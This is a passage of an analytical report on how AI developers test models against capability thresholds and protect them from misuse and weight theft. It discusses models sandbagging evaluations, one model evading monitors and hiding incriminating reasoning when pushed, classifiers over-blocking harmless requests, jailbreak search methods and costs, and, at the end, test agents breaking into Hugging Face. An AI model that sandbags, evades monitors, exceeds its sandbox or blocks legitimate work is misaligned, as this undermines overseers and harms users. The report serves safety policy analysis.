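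Anthropic did not name the trial, but the description fits one that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site's paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI and biology. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

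The tasks represented the work of reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One of the trial's researchers says in an account published by METR (2026) that the result surprised many experts.

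This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because there were only nine successes in all. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A doubling matters a great deal when a single success could kill thousands of people, but by the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

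AI appeared to help somewhat more with individual tasks. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 40 of 64 without it. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in the full sample narrowly missed significance. Active Site also found the AI group ahead in 16 of 17 finer comparisons. These findings are compatible with the main result, because a modest improvement at one stage would barely affect the number of people who finish every task.

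Models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours on problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI did better than novices who had only the internet, and even better than experts. A company that saw only this study might conclude that its models had crossed the threshold for helping amateurs, while a company that saw only the laboratory trial might conclude that they had not. The most likely explanation for the different results is that models had made expert knowledge easy to get but helped much less with hands-on laboratory work, at least in mid-2025.

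Active Site's results appeared in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic itself complains that studies of this kind take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A new trial of newer models would have the same problem.

The trial also covers only the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, the one for people with basic training. An equivalent trial for the upper threshold would require many well-funded teams to design new weapons, which would itself be dangerous. Companies will have to rely on partial simulations and expert opinion for that threshold.

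### Losing the ability to rule out automated AI research

Anthropic had a similar experience with AI research, where the erosion took about a year. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected later models to come close to the threshold then in force, which concerned fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. It therefore committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage by future frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026).

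Opus 4.6 then saturated the automated tests of autonomy, scoring so close to the top that the tests could no longer distinguish it from a more capable model. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR (2026) considered the survey little evidence about risk. The sample was small, and the respondents had to estimate the model's limits from the uses they happened to have tried.

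METR was also running out of tests that were hard enough. It describes a model by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so one success or failure moves the score on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR therefore stopped giving precise estimates in that range. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach it, The Decoder reported. METR could still have recognised a much more capable model, but could not have measured it accurately.

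In September 2026, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff (METR, 2026). It also had 10 business days of access to run a few extra evaluations, which played a supporting part.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic was less confident than before about AI research because its task-based tests no longer distinguished between models, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its main codebases. The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

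Even for a single model, the size of the improvement depended on the measure. The August report covers Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic uses only internally. On Anthropic's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz reads as about a month of normal progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and gave it fewer general skills. If so, a company that watched only the index would have missed most of the improvement in the ability the threshold covers.

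On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

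METR based its assessment on a longer investigation of research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the range extends from well below the threshold to far above it. The ambiguity remained even with more access. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

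Anthropic told prospective investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted findings.

Cotra also works out how much faster researchers must be working if progress has doubled, and the answer shows why staff surveys are so hard to interpret. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better algorithms. To double overall progress without extra computing power, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power too. In a simple model where the two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress:

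(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are rough. A survey could also mislead in the other direction. If staff said that AI had doubled their speed, the model implies that algorithms would be improving only about 1.4 times as fast (√2), even though the company might seem to have reached the threshold.

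The problem extends to public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026) presented METR's evaluations of such models and concluded that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure.

### Whether the answer arrives in time

An accurate test result is of little use if it arrives after the model is well past the threshold. Anthropic's first policy tried to prevent this by keeping a buffer between its current models and a threshold, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The company also had to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase, so a model that only just met the buffer would still be short of the threshold at its next test, even if it grew as much as the schedule allowed.

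Anthropic abandoned the buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the margin should be. In the same revision, it kept the fourfold trigger but raised the other one from three months' worth of improvements made after a model's initial training to six. Testing every three months had made its staff repeat evaluations when they could have been improving them.

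Both reasons are believable, and a thorough test twice a year may well detect more than a hasty one every quarter. But a company that cannot say how large a margin it needs has reason to choose a large one. Anthropic instead replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model.

The right interval also depends on the speed of progress. At the normal ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the buffer lasts about five months. Growth over six months is then ninefold, enough to take a model from outside the buffer to beyond the threshold.

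Under Anthropic's current policy, a Risk Report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier, and the next report may be six months away. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which removes much of the delay for public releases. For internal models, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. This helps less, because the requirement applies only once Anthropic has recognised the increased risk.

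Outside review adds more delay. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the date the Risk Report covered. If the pace of progress had doubled, effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time. Anthropic had released newer models by then, and the finding that its July models might have crossed the threshold came too late to affect how it handled them when they were new.

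Companies can save time by measuring the trend across models as well as each model. Unreleased models are important to include because the public sees them late or never. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models to Anthropic's data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Someone with access only to released models would have seen an older stage of the trend.

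### Treating doubt as a crossing

When test results are ambiguous, a company can act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out. Anthropic says it has done this, including when it turned on its stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025. OpenAI did the same with its controls on Astra in August 2026.

The rule fixes the most obvious weakness in the causal chain. Without it, a company could keep releasing models without extra protection as long as its tests stayed inconclusive, and would have little reason to improve them. The rule makes inconclusive results count against release, so a company that wants to avoid extra safeguards has to produce better evidence of safety.

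The rule must also state how high the chance of a crossing can be before the company has to respond, since no test can reduce that chance to zero. The sensible level depends on the cost of the response. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do $1 billion of expected harm, and that safeguards costing $50 million would prevent all of it. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of a crossing exceeds 5%. A company should therefore add them even after the clean results in the earlier example, which left chances of 9% and 19%. If the only adequate response were a halt costing $300 million, the chance would have to exceed 30%, and neither result would justify the halt.

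When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, precaution is easiest if safeguards are cheap. Anthropic says that the cost of its current protections was reasonable but that the cost of those for higher levels may not be. A company bears the whole cost of a halt but only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will tend to tolerate more doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold than the public would.

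False alarms also cause problems outside the company. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act. A company's inability to show that its model is safe may justify restricting that model, but it is a poor argument for making a competitor restrict a different one.

Anthropic's rewritten policy has also weakened the precautionary rule for AI research. In October 2024, the policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under version 3.4, a model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for AI research. That conclusion can trigger mandatory outside review and, in some circumstances, a commitment to delay. Under the earlier rule, METR's finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold would have been enough to rebut a claim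 that they were safely below it, but under the current wording the finding doesn't require Anthropic to act.

Anthropic can still choose to be cautious, and it allowed METR's review without having concluded that a model had crossed the threshold. But a rule that applies only once the company is convinced gives outsiders much less to rely on when the evidence is mixed, as it has looked all year.

### Models that recognise or undermine a test

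The discussion so far assumes that a model tries its best. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can make a dangerous capability look absent. A model may notice that it is being tested and still do its best, but evaluation awareness makes sandbagging easier because the model can underperform on tests and perform normally elsewhere.

Researchers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. This count is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic argues that awareness only partly undermines its assessments of whether models are misaligned. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them considerably, and much more so if the model is dangerous.

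Mowshowitz's last point matters most for the arithmetic. An average rate across all models is of little use if the dangerous ones are the most likely to hide what they can do. The earlier test detects 80% of crossings when models do their best. If a quarter of the models that have crossed hide it successfully, the detection rate drops to 60%, and the chance that a model with a clean result has crossed rises from 9% to 16%. If they all hide it, that chance is 32%, slightly higher than before the test, because only models that haven't crossed test positive.

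The best evidence that a current model could underperform in evaluations without detection comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. *Safety overview* reports that Astra could do this when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks on request. It had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information there.

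These results concern what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI did not find that it sandbags without being told to. In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that the model was concealing hidden reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers from this that the problem may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

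That is somewhat reassuring, though the evidence about Astra's inclinations comes partly from the kind of test that a sandbagging model could distort. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity does not have this weakness, because a model cannot produce working exploits without the ability to do so. Sandbagging makes low scores less trustworthy but not high ones, so it is most problematic when a company is trying to show that a model has not crossed a threshold.

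A year earlier, reading a model's reasoning had been one of the better defences. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), having another AI review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading gave METR further confidence. The Astra findings make reading a model's reasoning a weaker defence, because the absence of incriminating thoughts is less informative when the model can keep them out.

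Better monitors may partly solve this problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes experiments in which METR gave AI agents a second task alongside the official one and used another model to identify which agents were pursuing it. Detection depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. This is a problem for a company testing its most capable model, because it has no stronger model to use as the monitor.

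Anthropic instead argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities at all, because they are bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now. But the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to recognise. Anthropic accepts that if its claim about covert capabilities is false, many of the other claims in its assessment fail too.

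A company can check its evaluations against the model's everyday work, which does not look like a test. If the model performs noticeably better there than it did when tested, the company has found a problem with its evaluations. Mowshowitz expects this to expose deliberate sandbagging eventually, but is less confident that it would expose a model that merely puts less effort into some kinds of work. But the company has to start using the model before it has ruled out the danger. If the model could do harm from inside the laboratory, the company would be relying on its safeguards from the first day.

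## Safeguards against misuse and theft of the model

A model that crosses a threshold still has its dangerous capability, so the developer has to keep that capability away from people who would misuse it. An attacker can try to get help through the developer's own service or steal the model and run it elsewhere. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections address both routes and have been active since the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

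Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that amateurs trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. They would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a field. The jailbreak would also have to leave the quality of the answers largely intact. If such jailbreaks are scarce and stop working soon after someone finds them, amateurs can't get sustained help.

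This argument is sound for the attacker it describes. But Anthropic acknowledges that some attackers might get a complete plan in one short session and carry it out alone, and that its protection is weaker against anyone who needs only a little guidance. The attacker in Anthropic's upper weapons threshold is a team of trained biologists, who would probably need fewer answers than an amateur and whose questions would look more like ordinary research. Safeguards that work well at the lower threshold may therefore be much less effective at the upper one.

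### The layers between a request and an answer

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. By 2025 this safeguard was weak on its own, because anyone could look up universal jailbreaks that defeated most models' trained refusals.

Anthropic therefore added classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. To build them, the company listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. These might catch a request whose disguised wording gets past a filter that reads only text.

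OpenAI also sets limits by account. It makes its models refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitoring covers more of those users' activity at once. That helps against someone who splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces and asks about each in a new conversation.

Some people have good reasons to ask dangerous questions, so companies vet them and relax the filters for those they approve. Anthropic checks an organisation's legitimacy, its security and its record of following the rules. Vetting matters most in cybersecurity, where a criminal and a professional tester may type the same request and differ only in whether the target's owner has agreed. The exemptions also create a weak point, because an attacker could steal an approved customer's access key.

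The remaining layers work after the fact. Slower, more accurate classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that the live filters missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 to report a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch black markets for more of them. When it learns of a jailbreak, it has a model write many variations and retrains the classifiers on them.

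Anthropic tested this last step on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system. It trained a classifier on variations of the older half of the prompts and tested it on the newer half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, though releasing it could take days. A fundamentally new kind of attack might take weeks or months to fix.

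These safeguards protect only the traffic that passes through them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off.

### How hard the filters are to beat

Anthropic's main evidence at launch came from a public challenge to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four managed all eight. They took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. The answers they got were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's, although Anthropic notes that participants tended to move on as soon as an answer passed.

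Anthropic released a different system from the one in the challenge. The released classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), while the challenge was about chemical ones. They were also smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic accepted that they might be easier to beat. In automated tests, however, the release version blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had worked on an early version, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

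Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. Over a 60-day weapons project, that would allow at most 6 to 12 days of access. If amateurs need advice each time an experiment fails, most of their failures will fall on days when no help is available. But if they can save up their questions, they could ask several dozen in one afternoon. The prediction is reassuring only if Anthropic is right about how amateurs work, or if its monitoring catches them on the days when a jailbreak is available.

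Results from October 2026 make the older evidence look weaker. Anthropic built an automated system to search for ways around its biology classifiers and compared it with the best human entries in its bounty programmes. Across eight challenges and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

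This helps a company find and fix holes before a launch. It also means that a bounty programme with few finds was never very strong evidence that the safeguards were robust, because a better search would have found more. Fifty hours of skilled human work is no longer a good estimate of the effort an attacker needs if the attacker can automate the search too. In 2025 Anthropic considered secret jailbreaks an unlikely threat, partly because an attacker would have to find one well before the bounty hunters did. Whether that still holds depends on who has the better automated tools. Anthropic probably does for now, and an attacker also has to search on a live service, where Anthropic can close their accounts.

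An outside test gives a rough estimate of what it costs to bypass a model's safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, attacked four leading models under identical conditions, seeking help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers found universal jailbreaks, defined as those that worked on at least 75% of the requests in a field, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Where the testers found no universal jailbreak, the accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one.

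That cost would discourage many amateurs, but it is a small sum for a team with millions of dollars. The true cost may be far higher, since the figure is a lower limit that depends on how many attacks the testers tried. The test shows that good filters are feasible and that some leading companies had not matched them in mid-2026, but it can't show that a well-funded group would fail.

### From a refusal rate to a risk

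Companies more often publish a refusal rate. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If refusal were the only layer and attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of getting at least one answer from Astra and a more than 99% chance with Sol.

Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can overstate or understate the risk, depending on what the attacker does. If 8.5% of jailbreak techniques always worked on Astra and the rest never did, someone who repeated one technique ten times would still have only an 8.5% chance of success. Someone who tried ten unrelated techniques would have a 59% chance of finding one that works, and could then use it for every later question. The average refusal rate is the same in both cases, but an attacker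 who has found a working technique is never refused when using it. This is why Anthropic and FAR.AI concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

The remaining danger also depends on what the 8.5% of requests that got through were for. It would be small if they were mostly borderline requests, but large if they were for working exploits. OpenAI's tests also consist of deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, so the figures don't measure how often the models refuse undisguised requests.

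The other layers make a high refusal rate more valuable, because each refusal gives the company a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers and keeps trying until each one arrives. Every refused attempt carries a 1% chance that the company closes the account for good. With Astra, the chance of getting any one answer before losing the account is:

0.085 / (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.01) ≈ 90%

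The chance of getting all 20 is 0.903^20, or about 13%. The same calculation for Sol gives about 75%. Detecting only one refused attempt in a hundred therefore turns a modest obstacle into a serious one, but only in combination with the higher refusal rate. An attacker who can freely open new accounts avoids most of this obstacle, and one with a universal jailbreak triggers few refusals to detect. In either case, the company depends on classifiers that inspect the answers and monitors that review whole conversations.

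### The price of false alarms

A filter can always block more attacks by blocking more of everything. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's classifiers, reported that an early version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or 3,800 more refusals per million conversations. If one conversation in a million came from a would-be attacker, thousands of legitimate users would be refused an answer for each attacker stopped. Anthropic later reduced both figures and described the extra computing at launch as moderate.

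Cybersecurity makes the trade-off harder because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, ranging from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, to benign ones, such as debugging. Between these extremes, it blocks penetration testing and exploit development because it cannot yet tell well enough who is authorised to do them. It intends to allow many searches for flaws that other models could already find, but still blocks a large share of them.

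Anthropic calls that extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, many jailbreaks only get answers to requests that the company considers fairly harmless. When the filter blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead, so after a false alarm the user still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

After users complained, Anthropic released an update in August that reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Such a large reduction suggests that most of the earlier blocking was unnecessary. But it does not show whether the filter still stops dangerous requests, so a company that loosens a filter also needs to repeat its jailbreak tests.

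Fixing jailbreaks, however, can also cause more harmless questions to be blocked. In Anthropic's retraining experiment, the share of harmless questions blocked in one set of advanced biology problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Each fix can make the product slightly worse, which gives a company with impatient customers a reason to tolerate some jailbreaks.

### Who decides that safeguards are sufficient

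The ASL-3 standard requires protections that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists seven criteria, including tests by simulated attackers, quick repairs and checks on trusted users. It does not specify how many hours of attack a safeguard must survive or what result counts as a failure. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then share it with the board.

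Anthropic therefore had to interpret its own standard before it could meet it. It took "robust" to mean that it had identified the likeliest paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It considered stricter readings, such as one that would also cover unlikely paths, but rejected them as out of proportion to their benefits. It avoided a numerical target because, it said, nobody can estimate the risk from real-world statistics. That's fair, but almost any serious effort would create "significant obstacles", so the standard is too easy to meet for a danger on this scale.

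The US government applied a very different standard in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

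In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that no tester had found a universal one. It said that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any company, and that holding everyone to this standard would stop all new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

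Judging by the evidence Anthropic published, this jailbreak added very little danger, and a rule against every jailbreak would be unworkable. But Anthropic's defence also has a weakness. The company has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that gives no help beyond what available tools already provide gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

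That baseline changes over time. One of Anthropic's examples is a software flaw called Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model discover it would have been serious in December 2021 but would not matter today. A changing baseline is reasonable for a flaw that everyone now knows about. If it were applied to general abilities, though, each company could excuse its own leaks by pointing to its competitors' models. The fixed baselines in the capability thresholds are meant to prevent this "risk creep."

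FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard built entirely from defences that developers already use, so developers that lag behind can't easily dismiss it as unrealistic. But even the best current defences might be too weak for the next model.

A more useful test would check whether breaking the safeguards costs more than the attacker in the threat model can spend, and whether the company usually finds and fixes a vulnerability before that attacker can finish the work. FAR.AI's dollar figures and Anthropic's repair times are early measurements of each. Neither is precise enough to settle a close case, but stating targets in advance would at least make it possible for a company to fail the test.

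Testers also learn more when they can see inside the system. Anthropic gave government testers in the United States and Britain direct access to its classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attempt came to getting through. Attackers normally see only that an attempt failed, so a safeguard that withstands these testers has passed a harder test than most attackers could mount.

### Why theft undoes the other safeguards

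All the protections so far depend on the attacker using the company's service. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers, where there are no classifiers, monitors or accounts to close. The stolen model still has its trained refusals, but further training can remove them fairly easily. Unlike a jailbreak, which a company can fix within days, the theft cannot be undone. Publishing a model's weights has the same effect.

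Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a large model takes longer to steal. A thief who could send out 10 megabytes a second without raising an alarm would need a little over two days to steal a 2-terabyte model. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take about 230 days. In 2025, Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them over time.

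The security a model needs depends on who might try to steal its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
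| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people for years and up to $1 billion |

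RAND judged that no company could currently reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. By that assessment, a company acting alone cannot yet protect its model from theft by the strongest attackers.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was implementing its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is closest to SL3. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not make such capable attackers much more dangerous.

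That covers what these attackers would do with the model themselves, but not what happens if they leak or sell it. The exclusion also depends on such groups being rare. Once models with Astra's hacking ability are widely available, many more than ten groups may be able to build such attacks. A company that kept its security the same could then become vulnerable to attackers it used to be able to stop.

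Stronger models were supposed to have stronger protection. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required, at a minimum, security against state-level theft for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to pause that backed this requirement. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold that replaced the one in version 2.2.

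### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that ASL-3 was in force. The policy previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended footnote excludes all insiders working for a state, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not they work for one.

The definition of "sophisticated" covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights, though it still applies to employees who neither have such access nor can request it.

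Anthropic called the change a minor revision. The notice on its website described the old and new scope but gave no reason, though in the footnote the company promises better protection against these insiders as it prepares for higher security levels. The policy excludes powerful states on the grounds that they may gain little from the model. That reason doesn't apply to insiders, because a disgruntled engineer could hand the weights to a group that would gain a great deal.

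Critics objected to the timing, because a company's declaration that it has met a requirement means less if it has just relaxed that requirement. They also doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not published how many employees could request access or explained what counts as a system that processes weights. The gap may be tolerable if only a few dozen employees qualify, but if most researchers do, the standard leaves out much of the technical staff.

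Anthropic has good reasons not to promise to stop such insiders. Engineers need access to do their jobs, and even intelligence agencies have failed to prevent thefts by trusted employees. But RAND includes insiders at SL3, so Anthropic's standard falls below that level on this point. The two-person rule still hinders an engineer acting alone, although the amended standard no longer requires Anthropic to show that the rule is enough.

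Critics have also asked about employees of the cloud companies that host Claude, some of whom might be able to access the model's weights. Anthropic requires those companies to run equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders.

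## Safeguards against the model's own actions during development and use

Filters, account checks and locks on the weights protect a model from people who would misuse it, but they do much less to prevent harm that a model causes without anyone misusing it. Early frameworks concentrated on misuse and put their main check just before public release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the April 2025 version, describes an internal group that reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

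Checks completed before release are well timed to address misuse by customers, because customers cannot misuse a model until they have access to it.

A model's own actions can do harm as soon as it can run code or reach a network, which usually happens during training. By the time of a pre-release check, the model may have worked with tools for months. Some models never reach the check because the company builds them for research and doesn't plan to release them. A company must also choose protections for a model's first runs before it knows how dangerous the model is, because it learns that by running the model.

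Early frameworks partly covered development. METR found they typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's first framework set one threshold for deployment and another for further training, which Mowshowitz welcomed. But these measures depended on the model reaching a high level of capability, and below that level a company could leave the training environment unchanged.

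Checks before release can also miss problems that appear once people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Starting with a few employees kept the problem small, but those employees were already using the model before anyone knew about the failures.

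### What OpenAI's framework required during development

If a model under development reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. At the High level, the main requirement applies to deployment, but the framework also requires safeguards for large-scale internal use of models that reach High in cybersecurity.

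The Critical rule did not apply to the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so the research model did not have that rating either. The rule for High models also fit poorly, because "large-scale internal use" describes employees working with a model better than it describes a test of one.

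Some experts thought the models might have crossed the Critical threshold anyway, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Their case is reasonable, because the agents found unknown flaws and attacked another company's systems without human guidance, and OpenAI's technical report calls such systems "hardened". However, the threshold describes what a model can do, and hundreds of copies carried out the July attack. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. A company that tests one copy at a time may therefore underestimate the danger from many copies working together.

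OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with Californian and European law, has a similar gap. It applies to externally released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks from models getting around oversight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident began in early July during a safety test, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The company left out safeguards that it includes for customers, because the test can't measure the abilities of a model that refuses to attack. It relied mainly on isolating the agents from the internet and from each other.

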